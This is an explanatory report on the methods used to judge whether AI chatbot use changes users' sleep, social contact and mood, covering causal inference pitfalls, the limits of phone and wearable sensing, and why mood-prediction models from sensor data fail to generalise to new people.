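# Changes in users' sleep, social contact and mood as evidence of AI's effects

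## The question and the terms it needs

People who use AI chatbots heavily sometimes sleep less, see fewer people or feel worse. An *outward signal* is any such change in a user's life outside the conversation, whether a device senses it or the user reports it. For example, a watch can record a later bedtime, or a user can report a lower mood on a questionnaire. The question is whether outward signals that correlate with AI use are evidence of how a deployed model affects its users, or only evidence that some of those users were having a hard time.

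In an invented case, Nora starts chatting with an AI in bed at night. A month later, her watch shows her sleeping an hour less than before, and she tells her sister that she now sees friends once a week instead of three times. The chatbot may have caused these changes, but several other explanations fit the same facts.

### What could explain the change

The obvious explanation for these changes is that the AI caused them. A chatbot doesn't need sleep, so a conversation can continue until the user ends it, and someone who has already had two hours of company may not look for more.

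Causation could also run the other way. Perhaps Nora was sleeping badly or feeling lonely before she first opened the app, and started chatting because she was awake and alone. This is *reverse causation*, and it can happen within a single night. She wakes at two, can't get back to sleep, and chats until three. The *usage log*, the record a service keeps of when, how long and how someone used it, then has a long session next to a short sleep, and it would look much the same if the session had kept her up.

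A third factor could also have changed both, which is called *confounding*. If Nora's father died that month, grief could have disrupted her sleep, kept her away from her friends and made her want someone to talk to at midnight. A new job with late shifts could have had the same effects. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that unemployed and isolated people tend to watch a lot of television. People don't conclude from this that television made them unemployed.

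Finally, the measurement may have changed while Nora's sleep did not. Her watch records a *proxy* for sleep, a quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Here the proxy is mostly the stillness of her wrist; a phone might use its own inactivity. Suppose Nora used to read a paperback until one in the morning and now chats until one. A phone that counts inactivity as sleep would have counted the reading as sleep, so it would now show a large loss that did not happen. A movement tracker can err in the opposite direction. Walch and Chee (2025) point out in *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices* that it can mistake lying in bed with an electronic device for sleep. In that case, Nora could be losing more sleep to the chatbot than her watch shows.

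The device can change too. Most Apple Watch owners install the yearly software updates, and according to *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, ignoring the version can bias a comparison over time in either direction. *From Biosignals to Bedside* gives the same warning about sleep monitors, including those researchers use. An update in the month Nora started chatting could account for part of her missing hour.

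Her remark about her friends has a different weakness. It is a *self-report*, meaning what people say about themselves in a questionnaire, a diary or, here, to a sister. Self-reports can shift over time through recalibration, which *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* defines as a change in the respondent's internal standard. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain 5. A month of company on demand could similarly change how Nora rates her loneliness. She might rate herself lonelier because her idea of enough company has gone up, or less lonely because she has stopped expecting much from her friends.

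These accounts can all be true at once. Insomnia may send Nora to the chatbot, the chatbot may then keep her up longer still, and ten minutes of the hour may be due to a software update. Researchers therefore usually need to find out how much of the hour she would have lost without the chatbot.

### Three questions to keep apart

Sorting this out takes three questions, which need different evidence:

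1. Measurement: does the signal measure the state it stands for?
2. Cause: is the change due to the AI?
3. Comparison: is the change evidence about one model or design as against another?

The measurement question is most pressing for *digital phenotyping*, which means inferring a person's behavior or mental state from data that their phone, wearable or other devices produce. *New dimensions and new tools to realize the potential of RDoC* uses the term for both surveys that people answer on their phones and readings from sensors. *Passive sensing* is the part that runs in the background without asking the person anything. *Sensing Apps and Public Data Sets for Digital Phenotyping of Mental Health* describes the work as a stack of layers, with raw data such as location or keyboard input at the bottom and behavior such as sociability above it. Getting from behavior to a state of mind takes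 a further inference. Suppose Nora's phone stays at home all Saturday. The data record only the phone's location, and someone might infer from it that Nora stayed in, then that she saw nobody, and then that she was lonely. Each inference can be wrong even if the ones before it are right.

An experiment can show that AI caused a change without showing that the change was in sleep. Suppose a flawless experiment finds that a chatbot reduces the hours that phones lie idle at night. If participants used the chatbot only in time they would otherwise have spent reading a book, it had no effect on their sleep.

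Developers most need to answer the comparison question, and it is easy to skip. Suppose the chatting did make Nora lose her hour. A video game or a rival company's chatbot might have had the same effect. To attribute the loss to a particular model, or to a feature such as a reply that ends by inviting another message, someone has to compare Nora with people like her who had a different model or lacked the feature. People usually choose their own products, and those who want company choose differently from those who want help with a spreadsheet. If users of one app turn out lonelier than users of another, their reasons for choosing it may explain the whole difference.

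Evidence of this kind is scarce. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, found little scientific support for general causal links between design features and emotional or relational harms, but judged the risks serious enough to legislate on anyway. Its glossary reserves "companion chatbot" for products that companies design and market for emotional support or social interaction, but the study concluded that the distinction between those products and general chatbots that people happen to use for company is not meaningful for policy purposes. This report therefore defines an *AI companion* as a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.

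### What tests of a model's replies leave out

Developers and researchers already test models for harmful behavior toward users, but those tests don't settle the matter. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is an ambitious example. It uses a language model to play a teenage or adult user in six-turn conversations with the model under test. Another model then judges whether the replies show desirable behavior, such as encouraging healthy coping, or avoid undesirable behavior, such as undermining the user's other relationships. The suite has 809 such criteria.

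The benchmark's simulated user has no sleep or social life for a model to affect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that the benchmark measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves", and that a model can pass a test of supporting users' agency without having made anyone more autonomous. They add that even conversations of several turns cannot represent slow processes such as growing dependence.

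Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, locate some harms in the person rather than the text. A reader can identify a toxic reply by reading it, but finding out whether a manipulative reply changed someone's decision, or a warm one made someone dependent, requires measuring the person. In Nora's case, every reply could be kind and sensible, and the only problem may be that it is one in the morning. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already made human interaction a separate layer of safety testing, arguing that tests of a system in isolation miss its effects on the people who use it.

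Still, reply tests can compare models without the self-selection that affects outward signals, because a tester can put every model through the same scenarios. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Experiments on people must first link a pattern in the replies to a human outcome, and testers can then look for that pattern cheaply in new models.

### Comparing people and comparing days

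Without an experiment, researchers rely on associations. In a *between-person association*, heavier users differ from lighter users. In a *within-person association*, the same person differs between times of heavier and lighter use. The two can differ completely, as in these invented figures for four people over a month.

| Person | Daily chat, lighter days | Sleep after lighter days | Daily chat, heavier days | Sleep after heavier days |
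|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 min | 8 h 00 | 15 min | 8 h 00 |
| Ben | 20 min | 7 h 40 | 40 min | 7 h 40 |
| Carla | 60 min | 6 h 50 | 100 min | 6 h 50 |
| Dev | 90 min | 6 h 30 | 150 min | 6 h 30 |

Carla and Dev, the heavy users, average 6 hours 40 minutes of sleep, while Ana and Ben average 7 hours 50. A survey that asked each of them once about chatbots and sleep would find this 70-minute gap. But nobody in the table sleeps less after a day of heavier use. The gap may have other causes, such as Dev working nights and Carla having had insomnia since her twenties.

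If every figure in the last column were ten minutes higher, the two associations would point in opposite directions, with heavy users sleeping less than light users but each person sleeping more after chatting more. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn that it can mislead anyone who assumes a pattern between people also holds within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer typos than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more typos when typing faster.

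Within-person data do not settle the question of cause, as Rohrer and Murayama (2023) explain in *These are not the effects you are looking for*. Comparing Dev with himself removes the influence of whatever stays constant about him, such as his age or temperament, including things no researcher thought to ask about, but it leaves the influence of what changes from day to day. A quarrel or a deadline can produce both a heavy evening of chat and a bad night's sleep. Reverse causation also remains possible, since a sleepless night can also lead to a long session.

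The flat rows in the table do not rule out harm from the chatbot either. Rohrer and Murayama note that a within-person association can miss an effect that takes longer to develop than the study lasts. If six months of late chatting has slowly moved Dev's bedtime from eleven to one, his heavy and light days in any given month will look alike, and the harm will appear only when he is compared with Ana.

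### One person and the average

Suppose Nora asks her doctor whether the chatbot is reducing her sleep. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) define the effect of an action on one individual as a contrast between the outcomes with and without the action. Here, Y(1) is Nora's nightly sleep this month with the chatbot, and Y(0) is her nightly sleep in the same month without it. If Y(1) is six hours and Y(0) is seven, the chatbot reduced her sleep by an hour a night. But she lived through the month only once, with the chatbot, so nobody can observe Y(0). Her sleep the month before can be used as a substitute, but the comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else affecting her sleep changed in between.

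An average over many people is within reach. In a *deactivation experiment*, people chosen at random stop using a product for a time, and researchers have run one with ChatGPT. The reasoning takes two steps:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average Y(1) − average Y(0) = average sleep of those who continued − average sleep of those who stopped

The first step is arithmetic. The second holds because people were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups do not differ systematically in how they would have slept with or without the chatbot. The trial therefore estimates the average of the individual effects, even though no one has observed any of them.

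One condition for measuring an effect in a trial, which Hernán and Robins discuss, is that a person's outcome must not depend on what happens to other participants. This matters a good deal for social contact. If Nora keeps her chatbot while a friend in the same trial gives his up and starts calling her, her social life improves as well. The difference between the groups shrinks, and the trial understates the effect.

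The average also doesn't answer Nora's question. If half of users gain thirty minutes of sleep and half lose thirty, the average effect is zero even though everyone's sleep changed. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that a result can be true on average without being true of most people in the group. A company deciding whether to change a feature for millions of users can act on an average, though it should also want to know about the users far from it. An average is less useful to a doctor treating one patient. Nora could get closer to an answer by randomly choosing which weeks to use the chatbot and comparing them with the weeks without it, as long as the effects of one week don't linger into the next.

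### The size of an effect

Sleep is measured in minutes and loneliness in points on a questionnaire. To put such outcomes on one scale, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. The result is in *standard deviation (SD) units*. For example, if a loneliness scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, a chatbot that raises scores by 2 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that moves a person from the middle of a hundred people to about 58th place, counting from the least lonely.

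Suppose people's average nightly sleep has a standard deviation of one hour. Nora's lost hour is then 1 SD, enough to take her from the middle to about the sixteenth-shortest sleeper in a hundred. An effect of 0.1 SD is six minutes. But the standard deviation depends on the sample. Among students who all keep similar hours, it might be thirty minutes, and the same six minutes would be 0.2 SD. An average loss of six minutes may also mean either that everyone lost six minutes or that one user in ten lost an hour and the rest lost nothing.

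## What phones and wearables can measure about sleep, social contact and mood

Finding out whether Nora lost an hour of sleep or six minutes requires a device accurate enough to distinguish the two. Researchers have been trying to infer behavior and mood from phones for about twenty years. The practice has had several names. *Personal Sensing* (Mohr, Zhang and Schueller, 2017) traces "reality mining" to 2006, "personal sensing" to 2009 and "digital phenotyping" to 2015. The practice spread with the smartphone, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 72% in 2016.

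Much of this work comes from psychiatry, where researchers hope to detect worsening depression between appointments, so the studies below are mostly about depression. None is about chatbots, but they are still relevant because a signal that can barely identify people with diagnosed depression will probably be poor at identifying people whom a chatbot has made slightly sadder.

### From a sensor to a state of mind

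Mohr and colleagues propose a four-step scheme for inferring mental states from sensor data. Sensors produce raw data, and software turns it into features, such as the number of places a person visited. Those features suggest behaviors, such as staying at home, and the behaviors suggest a mental state, such as depression.

Phones and wearables record raw data such as GPS coordinates, acceleration, light levels and the times when the screen turns on. Location and movement data are the most common kinds in the studies that *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026) reviews. Some of the data are often missing. In *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring*, Shahnovsky, Ekstein and colleagues (2026) followed 99 adolescents through a phone app for up to 25 weeks. Nobody supplied data for all 25 weeks, and the average was about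 18. Some participants changed phones, some switched to an iPhone, which could not run the app, and some dropped out. Gaps like these are a particular problem in research on mood because people with depressive symptoms tend to contribute less data, so their worst weeks may be the most likely to be missing.

Features depend on rules that someone has to choose. Moshe, Terhorst and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, studied 60 adults who owned an iPhone and an Oura ring, a sensor that people wear on a finger. The researchers set aside GPS readings from when a person was moving and grouped the rest into places. They labeled as home the place with the most readings between midnight and six in the morning. They also calculated how evenly each person divided their time between places, a feature called location entropy:

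entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time that the person spends at place i. Someone who splits their time equally between home and work scores 0.69. Someone who spends nine-tenths of their time at home and the rest at work scores 0.33, and someone who never goes out scores 0.

A rule that suits most people can fail badly for some. Suppose Dev, one of the heavy users in the earlier table, works nights. The midnight-to-six rule would label his workplace as home and count every extra shift as another night spent at home.

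Inferring behavior from these features requires information that the phone doesn't record. Low location entropy may mean that someone is withdrawing from other people, but they may also have the flu or work from home. Moshe and colleagues collected their data in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns alone could explain low entropy. Even then, people whose locations varied less had somewhat more symptoms of depression.

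For the last step, researchers usually look for patterns in the sensor data that match people's answers to a questionnaire. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used only phones. Of these, 41 compared the phone data with a clinical scale, typically a questionnaire, 18 with short questions that people answered during the day, and only three with a physiological measure, such as an overnight recording in a sleep laboratory. A depression score from a phone is therefore usually an estimate of what the person would have said if asked. If a month with a chatbot changes how Nora rates her own loneliness, a model trained on ratings like hers can't correct for the change, because it has no independent measure to check them against. The median study had 52 participants, and models trained on such small samples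 often fail on new people.

### Sleep

The simplest way to infer sleep from a phone is to assume that the owner is asleep when the phone is idle. Shahnovsky and colleagues did this with hourly records of screen use. Their participants were 11 to 18 years old and had all recently had suicidal thoughts or behavior. The rules were as follows:

- An hour counts as inactive if the screen was in use for less than 60 seconds.
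- Sleep begins at the first inactive hour between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. that follows an active one.
- Sleep ends at the first hour between 6 and 11 a.m. with more than 60 seconds of use.
- The length of sleep is the time between the two.

These rules sometimes gave impossible results, such as a person waking up before falling asleep. The researchers discarded about 5,800 of 16,200 nights (36%) for such reasons.

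On the remaining nights the adolescents appeared to sleep for 8.70 hours on average. Shahnovsky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents reported about 8.25 hours, while *actigraphy*, the recording of movement with a device on the wrist, gave about 6.9. They attribute their longer figure to their method, which counts all the time between the last use at night and the first in the morning as sleep, even if the teenager spends some of it reading or lying awake. Some of the gap may exist because the two studies followed different adolescents. But one would expect this method to give longer figures, and Shahnovsky and colleagues describe theirs as a proxy "rather than verified sleep."

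A phone can also use its motion and light sensors to estimate sleep. *Comparison of Sleep Features Across Smartphone Sensors, Actigraphy, and Diaries* (Kirshenbaum, 2025) tested an app that does this, called EARS, on 29 healthy college students for a week. The students filled in a sleep diary each morning, and 13 also wore an actigraph.

| Phone estimate compared with | Bedtime | Rising time | Time in bed |
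|---|---|---|---|
| Diary (29 students) | 20 min later (SD 98) | 22 min earlier (SD 90) | 42 min shorter (SD 128) |
| Actigraphy (13 students) | 22 min earlier (SD 108) | 2.5 min later (SD 120) | 24 min longer (SD 163) |

The phone data probably differ from the diaries because people keep using their phones after getting into bed and pick them up again in the morning before getting out. Neither source measures when the student fell asleep, since the phone records when its owner put it down and the diary records when the student got into bed.

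The phone and the diary differed modestly on average, but the differences varied widely. If the differences in time in bed follow a bell curve, the two disagreed by more than two hours on over a third of nights. Day-to-day correlations between them ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Kirshenbaum judges the agreement acceptable and notes that no average difference was statistically significant. With 29 people, that is weak reassurance, since the data were compatible with an average error anywhere from a 71-minute underestimate by the phone to an 18-minute overestimate. The study required students with unusually irregular waking times, so steadier sleepers might be easier to measure. Two of the paper's authors have a stake in the company that licenses the app.

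Averaging over many nights reduces random error. If Nora's phone made random errors of this size, the error in a thirty-night average would be about 23 minutes, and the error in the difference between two such months would be about 33 minutes. Her lost hour would be barely detectable. A loss of six minutes would be too small to detect in her data alone, but could be detectable across thousands of users. Averaging only works if the errors are unrelated to how much people use the chatbot.

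Wearables don't rely on phone use to detect sleep, and some use more than a lack of movement. The Oura ring adds heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats and the strength of the pulse, and a machine-learning model uses them to tell sleep from waking. Moshe and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ring's estimates of total sleep time each night agreed closely with those from *polysomnography*, the laboratory recording of brain waves, heartbeat and breathing.

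### A chat at two in the morning

Suppose Nora puts her phone down at 11 p.m. and falls asleep at 11:30. She wakes at 1:30, lies awake until 3:00, then sleeps until 7:00 and picks up her phone. She has slept for six hours. The next night is the same, except that she chats with an AI on her phone from 2:00 to 2:30, while she is awake anyway.

What the phone makes of these nights depends on the rule:

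| Rule for inferring sleep | Night without the chat | Night with the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken stretch of inactivity | 8 h 00 | 4 h 30 |
| All inactive time between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 8 h 00 | 7 h 30 |
| First inactivity at night to first use in the morning | 8 h 00 | 8 h 00, with 30 min awake |
| Her actual sleep | 6 h 00 | 6 h 00 |

Shahnovsky and colleagues used the third rule, which doesn't change the measured length of sleep. But they also counted screen use between 2 and 6 a.m. as time awake, so the night with the chat still looks worse. Under the first rule, Nora appears to lose three and a half hours of sleep because of half an hour of chatting, when in fact she lost none.

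The phone counts chatting with an AI as being awake, so phone-inferred sleep will be associated with AI use even if no chatbot has ever kept anyone up. A larger sample won't remove the association, and neither will randomizing the nights on which Nora chats. If she sleeps six hours either way, the first rule will still show a large loss of sleep on the nights with a chat.

The chat may also do real harm. If it absorbs her and she stays awake until four, she loses an hour of sleep. The phone would record the chat, but it could not distinguish the hour she spent awake afterward from sleep.

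The problem also affects comparisons between products. If Nora chats on a laptop instead, her idle phone records eight hours of sleep, even if the conversation keeps her up until four. A chatbot used mostly on phones would then look worse for sleep than an identical one used mostly on computers.

A sensor that doesn't depend on the phone avoids most of this problem. *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* (Aledavood, 2025) measured sleep with actigraphs and bed sensors. A wrist device may still have a milder version of the problem. It detects movement, so it might record Nora as awake when she is chatting but asleep when she lies awake without moving.

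### Social contact

Phones record some social contact directly, through calls and text messages. Aledavood used the times of calls and texts over the phone network as a proxy for social activity in 188 participants, some in treatment for a major depressive episode and others healthy. In the two weeks before each depression questionnaire, longer incoming calls were associated with milder depression, and longer outgoing calls with more severe depression. Total call time would have combined these opposite associations. Perhaps people who feel worse call others for help, and people whose friends call them have more support, but the data can't confirm this.

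Mohr and colleagues describe a study that used the timing and frequency of a person's calls and texts to sort their contacts into family, friends and colleagues with more than 90% accuracy. But people don't speak often to everyone they are close to, and much of their contact takes place in person or in other apps. If a group of friends moved from text messages to WhatsApp, their messages would no longer appear in the phone network's records. Age also affects the records, since younger people tend to text rather than call.

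Phones can measure in-person contact only indirectly. Bluetooth can detect other devices up to about 15 meters away. In an early experiment that Mohr and colleagues call classic, researchers used it to distinguish friends from other acquaintances, because friends tended to be near each other in the evenings and on weekends. The method works only if people leave their phones discoverable, and few do. Proximity is also only a rough measure of social contact, since a person is near far more phones on a crowded train than at dinner with a sister.

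Location data show where a phone is, not who is with its owner, although more time at home generally goes with more severe depression.

A microphone can measure social contact more directly, since software can detect that people are talking without storing what they say. But if the software detects only speech, someone who spends the evening talking aloud to a chatbot could be recorded as having had a sociable night. As with sleep inferred from phone use, the AI use would then change the measurement, this time making the chatbot look harmless.

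All of these methods measure how much contact there was or might have been, but they reveal little about its quality. For example, an hour-long argument and an hour-long reunion can look the same in a call log.

### Mood

No sensor in a phone or watch measures mood, so researchers either infer it from the other signals or ask people how they feel. Mohr and colleagues describe mood and stress as less directly tied to sensor data than sleep and social context, which sensors can at least partly observe. In the earliest study they cite, from 2010, students felt sadder and more stressed when they made fewer calls, sent fewer texts, were near fewer Bluetooth devices and spread their time over fewer places.

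In *Variability in self-reported depression symptomology and associated behavioral markers in digital phenotyping* (2025), a study of 62 patients with major depressive episodes, the links between depression severity and phone data differed from one patient to another. For example, one person may stop going out when they feel low, while another may avoid being at home.

The alternative is to ask people about their mood several times a day. Moshe and colleagues had an app ask "How are you feeling right now?" each morning, afternoon and evening. Participants rated how positive and how energized they felt, each on a scale from −4 to 4. This takes seconds and doesn't require anyone to remember the past month, but it has the other weaknesses of self-reports and is no longer passive sensing. When Moshe and colleagues predicted symptoms of depression, the model that combined the devices' data with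 these answers did better than models that used only one of the two. This suggests that sensor data can add to what people report about their mood, but it gives little reason to stop asking them.

### What depression looks like in the data

How well, then, do these signals pick out people who are depressed? Lee, Kang and Lee (2026), in *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, reviewed 132 studies, mostly of phones and wearables, and pooled the results of 22 that compared depressed people with others. These are the sleep results, with positive numbers meaning more in the depressed group:

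| Measure | Studies | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep | 5 | 4.75 min | 2.46 to 7.04 | 0.01 to 10.27 |
| Time in bed | 3 | 31.81 min | 18.22 to 45.39 | 2.28 to 55.16 |
| Total sleep time | 8 | −2.65 min | −15.81 to 10.50 | −35.06 to 29.56 |
| Share of time in bed spent asleep | 8 | −2.89 points | −5.95 to 0.17 | −9.74 to 3.84 |

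Depressed people took slightly longer than others to fall asleep and spent half an hour longer in bed, but their total sleep did not differ significantly. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because some people with depression sleep less than usual and others sleep more, so the differences cancel out in the average. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the first two results and very low for the other two.

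A confidence interval gives a range for the average difference across all settings, while a *prediction interval* gives a range for the true difference in one new setting, with its own participants, devices and ways of scoring sleep. For total sleep, the prediction interval runs from 35 minutes less to 30 minutes more, so researchers starting a new study can't tell in advance whether depressed people in it will sleep less or more, on average, than everyone else. The interval covers only group averages, and individuals vary more widely.

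This makes it hard to use hours of sleep as a warning sign. If a chatbot made some of its users depressed, their average sleep might fall, rise or stay the same. Neither a steady average nor a drop would show whether they were depressed, though losing sleep is bad in itself.

The 4.75-minute difference in time to fall asleep looks more promising because its prediction interval stays just above zero, but it is much smaller than the errors in the student study, where phone and diary bedtimes differed by 20 minutes on average. A method that infers sleep from an idle phone can't measure time to fall asleep at all, because it counts minutes spent lying awake as sleep. The difference in time in bed is larger, but it comes from only three studies and 236 people.

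Other signals were no clearer. Depressed people moved less, by 0.71 SD on average, but the prediction interval ran from 2.18 SD less to 0.71 SD more. Some studies found that depressed people used their phones more, while others found less use or no difference. Most of the studies compared people at a single point in time, so even the consistent differences don't show whether the signal or the depression came first.

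If depression takes several forms, it might make sense to look for several patterns instead of one average. Lampe, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*, using 90 days of phone and wearable data from 297 depressed people. They measured sleep, physical activity, variation in heart rate, screen time and social contact, which they tracked through calls, texts and conversations that the microphone picked up. A statistical method sorted participants with similar profiles into two or three groups. One large group had moderate, fairly stable levels on all five measures. The others slept less and more erratically, spent more of the night awake, and had less variable heart rates and less social contact.

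People with the same diagnosis can have quite different device data, and many of them don't look especially unwell in it. The study by Lampe and colleagues had no control group of people without depression, so it can't show whether the large, stable group differed from the general population at all. It also can't show what any participant's data would have looked like before they became depressed.

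Oetzmann, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep and Activity Patterns in Depression From Wearable Data*, found similar variety in the Fitbit data of 623 people with recurrent depression, whom they grouped into four types of sleeper. Two of the types slept efficiently, one early and the other late. People mostly stayed in the same type over time, so a short or late night may reflect someone's usual sleep pattern more than how they are doing that month.

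Changes and irregularity may be more useful than totals. MIMS's *Changes in sleep, activity patterns hint at depression relapse* (2026) reports on 93 adults whose depression had responded to treatment and who then wore actigraphs for a median of 46 weeks. Twenty-three relapsed, and relapse was associated with more irregular sleep and a smaller difference between active and quiet parts of the day. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend comparing people with their own baselines instead of applying one threshold to everyone. To study a chatbot's effects, that baseline would have to come from before the person started using it. Nora's watch may have recorded one if she was already wearing it then, but the chatbot company has no data on her from before she signed up.

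## Why mood predictions from sensors often fail on new people

A company that can't ask its users how they feel might try to predict their mood from sensor data. It would train a model on people who supplied both sensor data and mood reports, then run the model on users who supply only sensor data. Researchers have published many such models, often with high scores, but the scores tend to fall sharply when someone tests the method on different people.

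### Training a model and scoring it

*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a typical procedure. For two weeks, an app recorded where people's phones were and asked about symptoms of depression up to three times a day. The researchers used the answers to separate people with at least mild depression from the rest. They turned the location data into 170 features, such as the share of time a person spent at home.

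The method that worked best, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until depressed people tend to get high scores and everyone else low ones. Müller and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the participants, scored the other 20%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

They reported the results as an *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Suppose three depressed people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people who aren't depressed score 0.7 and 0.3. The depressed person scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

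The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. It doesn't measure how many of the people above a given cutoff would be false alarms, which also depends on how rare the condition is. And because the AUC usually compares different people, a model can have a high AUC without tracking changes in any one person's mood.

### Why small studies flatter their own models

With 170 features and a few dozen people, some features will match depression by chance. A model that gives weight to these coincidences is *overfitting*, and it will do worse on people who don't share them. In Müller and colleagues' sample of 57 students, location data alone gave an AUC of 0.82, but adding step counts and demographic data lowered it to 0.72. Overfitting may explain the drop, since extra features give a model more coincidences to learn.

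Testing a model on people it wasn't trained on catches much of the problem. But many studies collect dozens of records from each participant, and if researchers split the records at random, the same person's records end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose Dev, who works nights, is depressed all term. A model can learn that someone who is out at 3 a.m. and home at noon is depressed, and then classify all of Dev's test records correctly without learning anything about depression.

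Models can often identify people by their routines. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a simple model up to 50 days of phone and Fitbit data from each of 705 participant-years, then tested whether it could match new days to the right participant-year. It was right 46% of the time, while guessing would be right about once in 700 tries. According to *Using Smartphone Sensor Paradata and Personalized Machine Learning Models*, a review of 64 sensing studies found that 45% had split their data in a way that overstated how well their models worked.

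Even with a careful split, the test is easy in other ways, since everyone in a study may attend the same university in the same term and answer the same questionnaire. *External validation* means testing a model on data from different people, ideally from another place or study. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning With Wearables*, found external validation in only one of 42 studies. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, reports this result as 2% of passive-sensing studies.

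The 42 studies are a narrow base for conclusions about the whole field, because Shen and colleagues included only journal articles about clinically diagnosed disorders, which excluded conference papers and research on everyday mood. Still, these studies are the kind that most need outside testing, since half had about 60 participants or fewer and 19 collected sensor data for a week or less.

### From 57 students to 5,262 people

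The students' AUC of 0.82 was in line with earlier work. *Automated Screening for Social Anxiety, Generalized Anxiety, and Depression* cites an AUC of 0.81 among 48 Dartmouth undergraduates and 0.74 among 73 residents of the Boston area. But Müller and colleagues also had data from 5,262 users of the same app across the United States, for whom the AUC was 0.57.

If scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.82 means depressed people score about 1.3 SD higher than others on average. At an AUC of 0.57, the gap is about 0.25 SD, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

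The researchers trained a new model on the national sample, using the same procedure, rather than reusing the students' model. The national sample had about ninety times as many people as the student sample, but the new model still had little predictive power. A model that used only demographic data such as age and education did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

Müller and colleagues trained separate models for groups of similar people, such as city dwellers aged 26 to 35, in case the national sample was too mixed for a single model. This didn't recover the lost accuracy. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either.

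Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university have similar schedules and rules as well as similar ages, so a student who stops going out stands out more than an adult would, because adults' routines vary more. The timing may also matter, since the student data came from the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was closing campuses, and the national data ended that February. With only 57 students, chance could also account for some of the 0.82.

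### Nine detectors on new data

In *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt nine published depression detectors to test whether they work on data other than their own. They ran the detectors on four datasets from two institutions and found that they did not generalize. The project then released the public dataset mentioned above and ran the nine detectors again. That dataset covers 497 students at one US university over the spring terms of 2018 to 2021.

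The results below are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of depressed cases that the detector gets right and the share of other cases that it gets right. Always guessing the more common answer scores 0.500.

| Test data | Range across the nine detectors |
|---|---|
| Later weeks from the same people, same year | 0.530 to 0.691 |
| A year left out of training | 0.498 to 0.536 |
| The other side of the pandemic's start | 0.497 to 0.528 |
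| The same people in a different year | 0.480 to 0.565 |

The detector with the best score in the top row, 0.691, fell to 0.502 on a year it hadn't seen. The top row is also the one where a model could benefit from recognizing people. The bottom row is more surprising because these students had taken part before, yet most of what the detectors had learned about them was useless a year later.

Xu and colleagues also tried newer methods designed to carry over from one population to another, but these did little better. The best was their own method, Reorder, which reached 0.547 on a left-out year. They described it as far from practical deployment.

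### What newer studies add

Asking people about their mood more often does not seem to solve the problem. GLOBEM's participants mostly reported their symptoms once a week, while *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used about seven reports a day from 282 students at a Korean university, more than 53,000 in all. It tested models on later data from the same students, on new students and on a different year's data. It found only a modest predictive signal, and methods designed to adapt to new people or years did not consistently beat simpler ones.

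Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, tried to predict changes in symptoms, a task closer to the one that matters for chatbots. Clinicians rated the depression and anxiety of 95 Korean adults twice, two weeks apart, while an app recorded their movement, screen use and app use. The model predicted whether each person's score would rise, fall or stay the same, with an AUC of 0.74 for depression and 0.69 for anxiety.

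But the model also used each person's starting score. Without it, the AUC fell to 0.57 for depression and 0.59 for anxiety. The researchers tested the reduced model more strictly, but that explains little of the drop, since the full depression model still reached 0.72 under the stricter test. Without the starting scores, accuracy for depression fell to 47%. Always predicting "unchanged" would have done equally well, because 45 of the 95 people had unchanged scores.

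A starting score can predict change without any information about what happened in between. Someone who starts at zero can't improve, and someone rated on an unusually bad day will probably look better two weeks later. Most participants were healthy, so there was little change to predict. Among those whose depression score changed, the average change was about two and a half points, on a scale where scores up to seven count as no depression.

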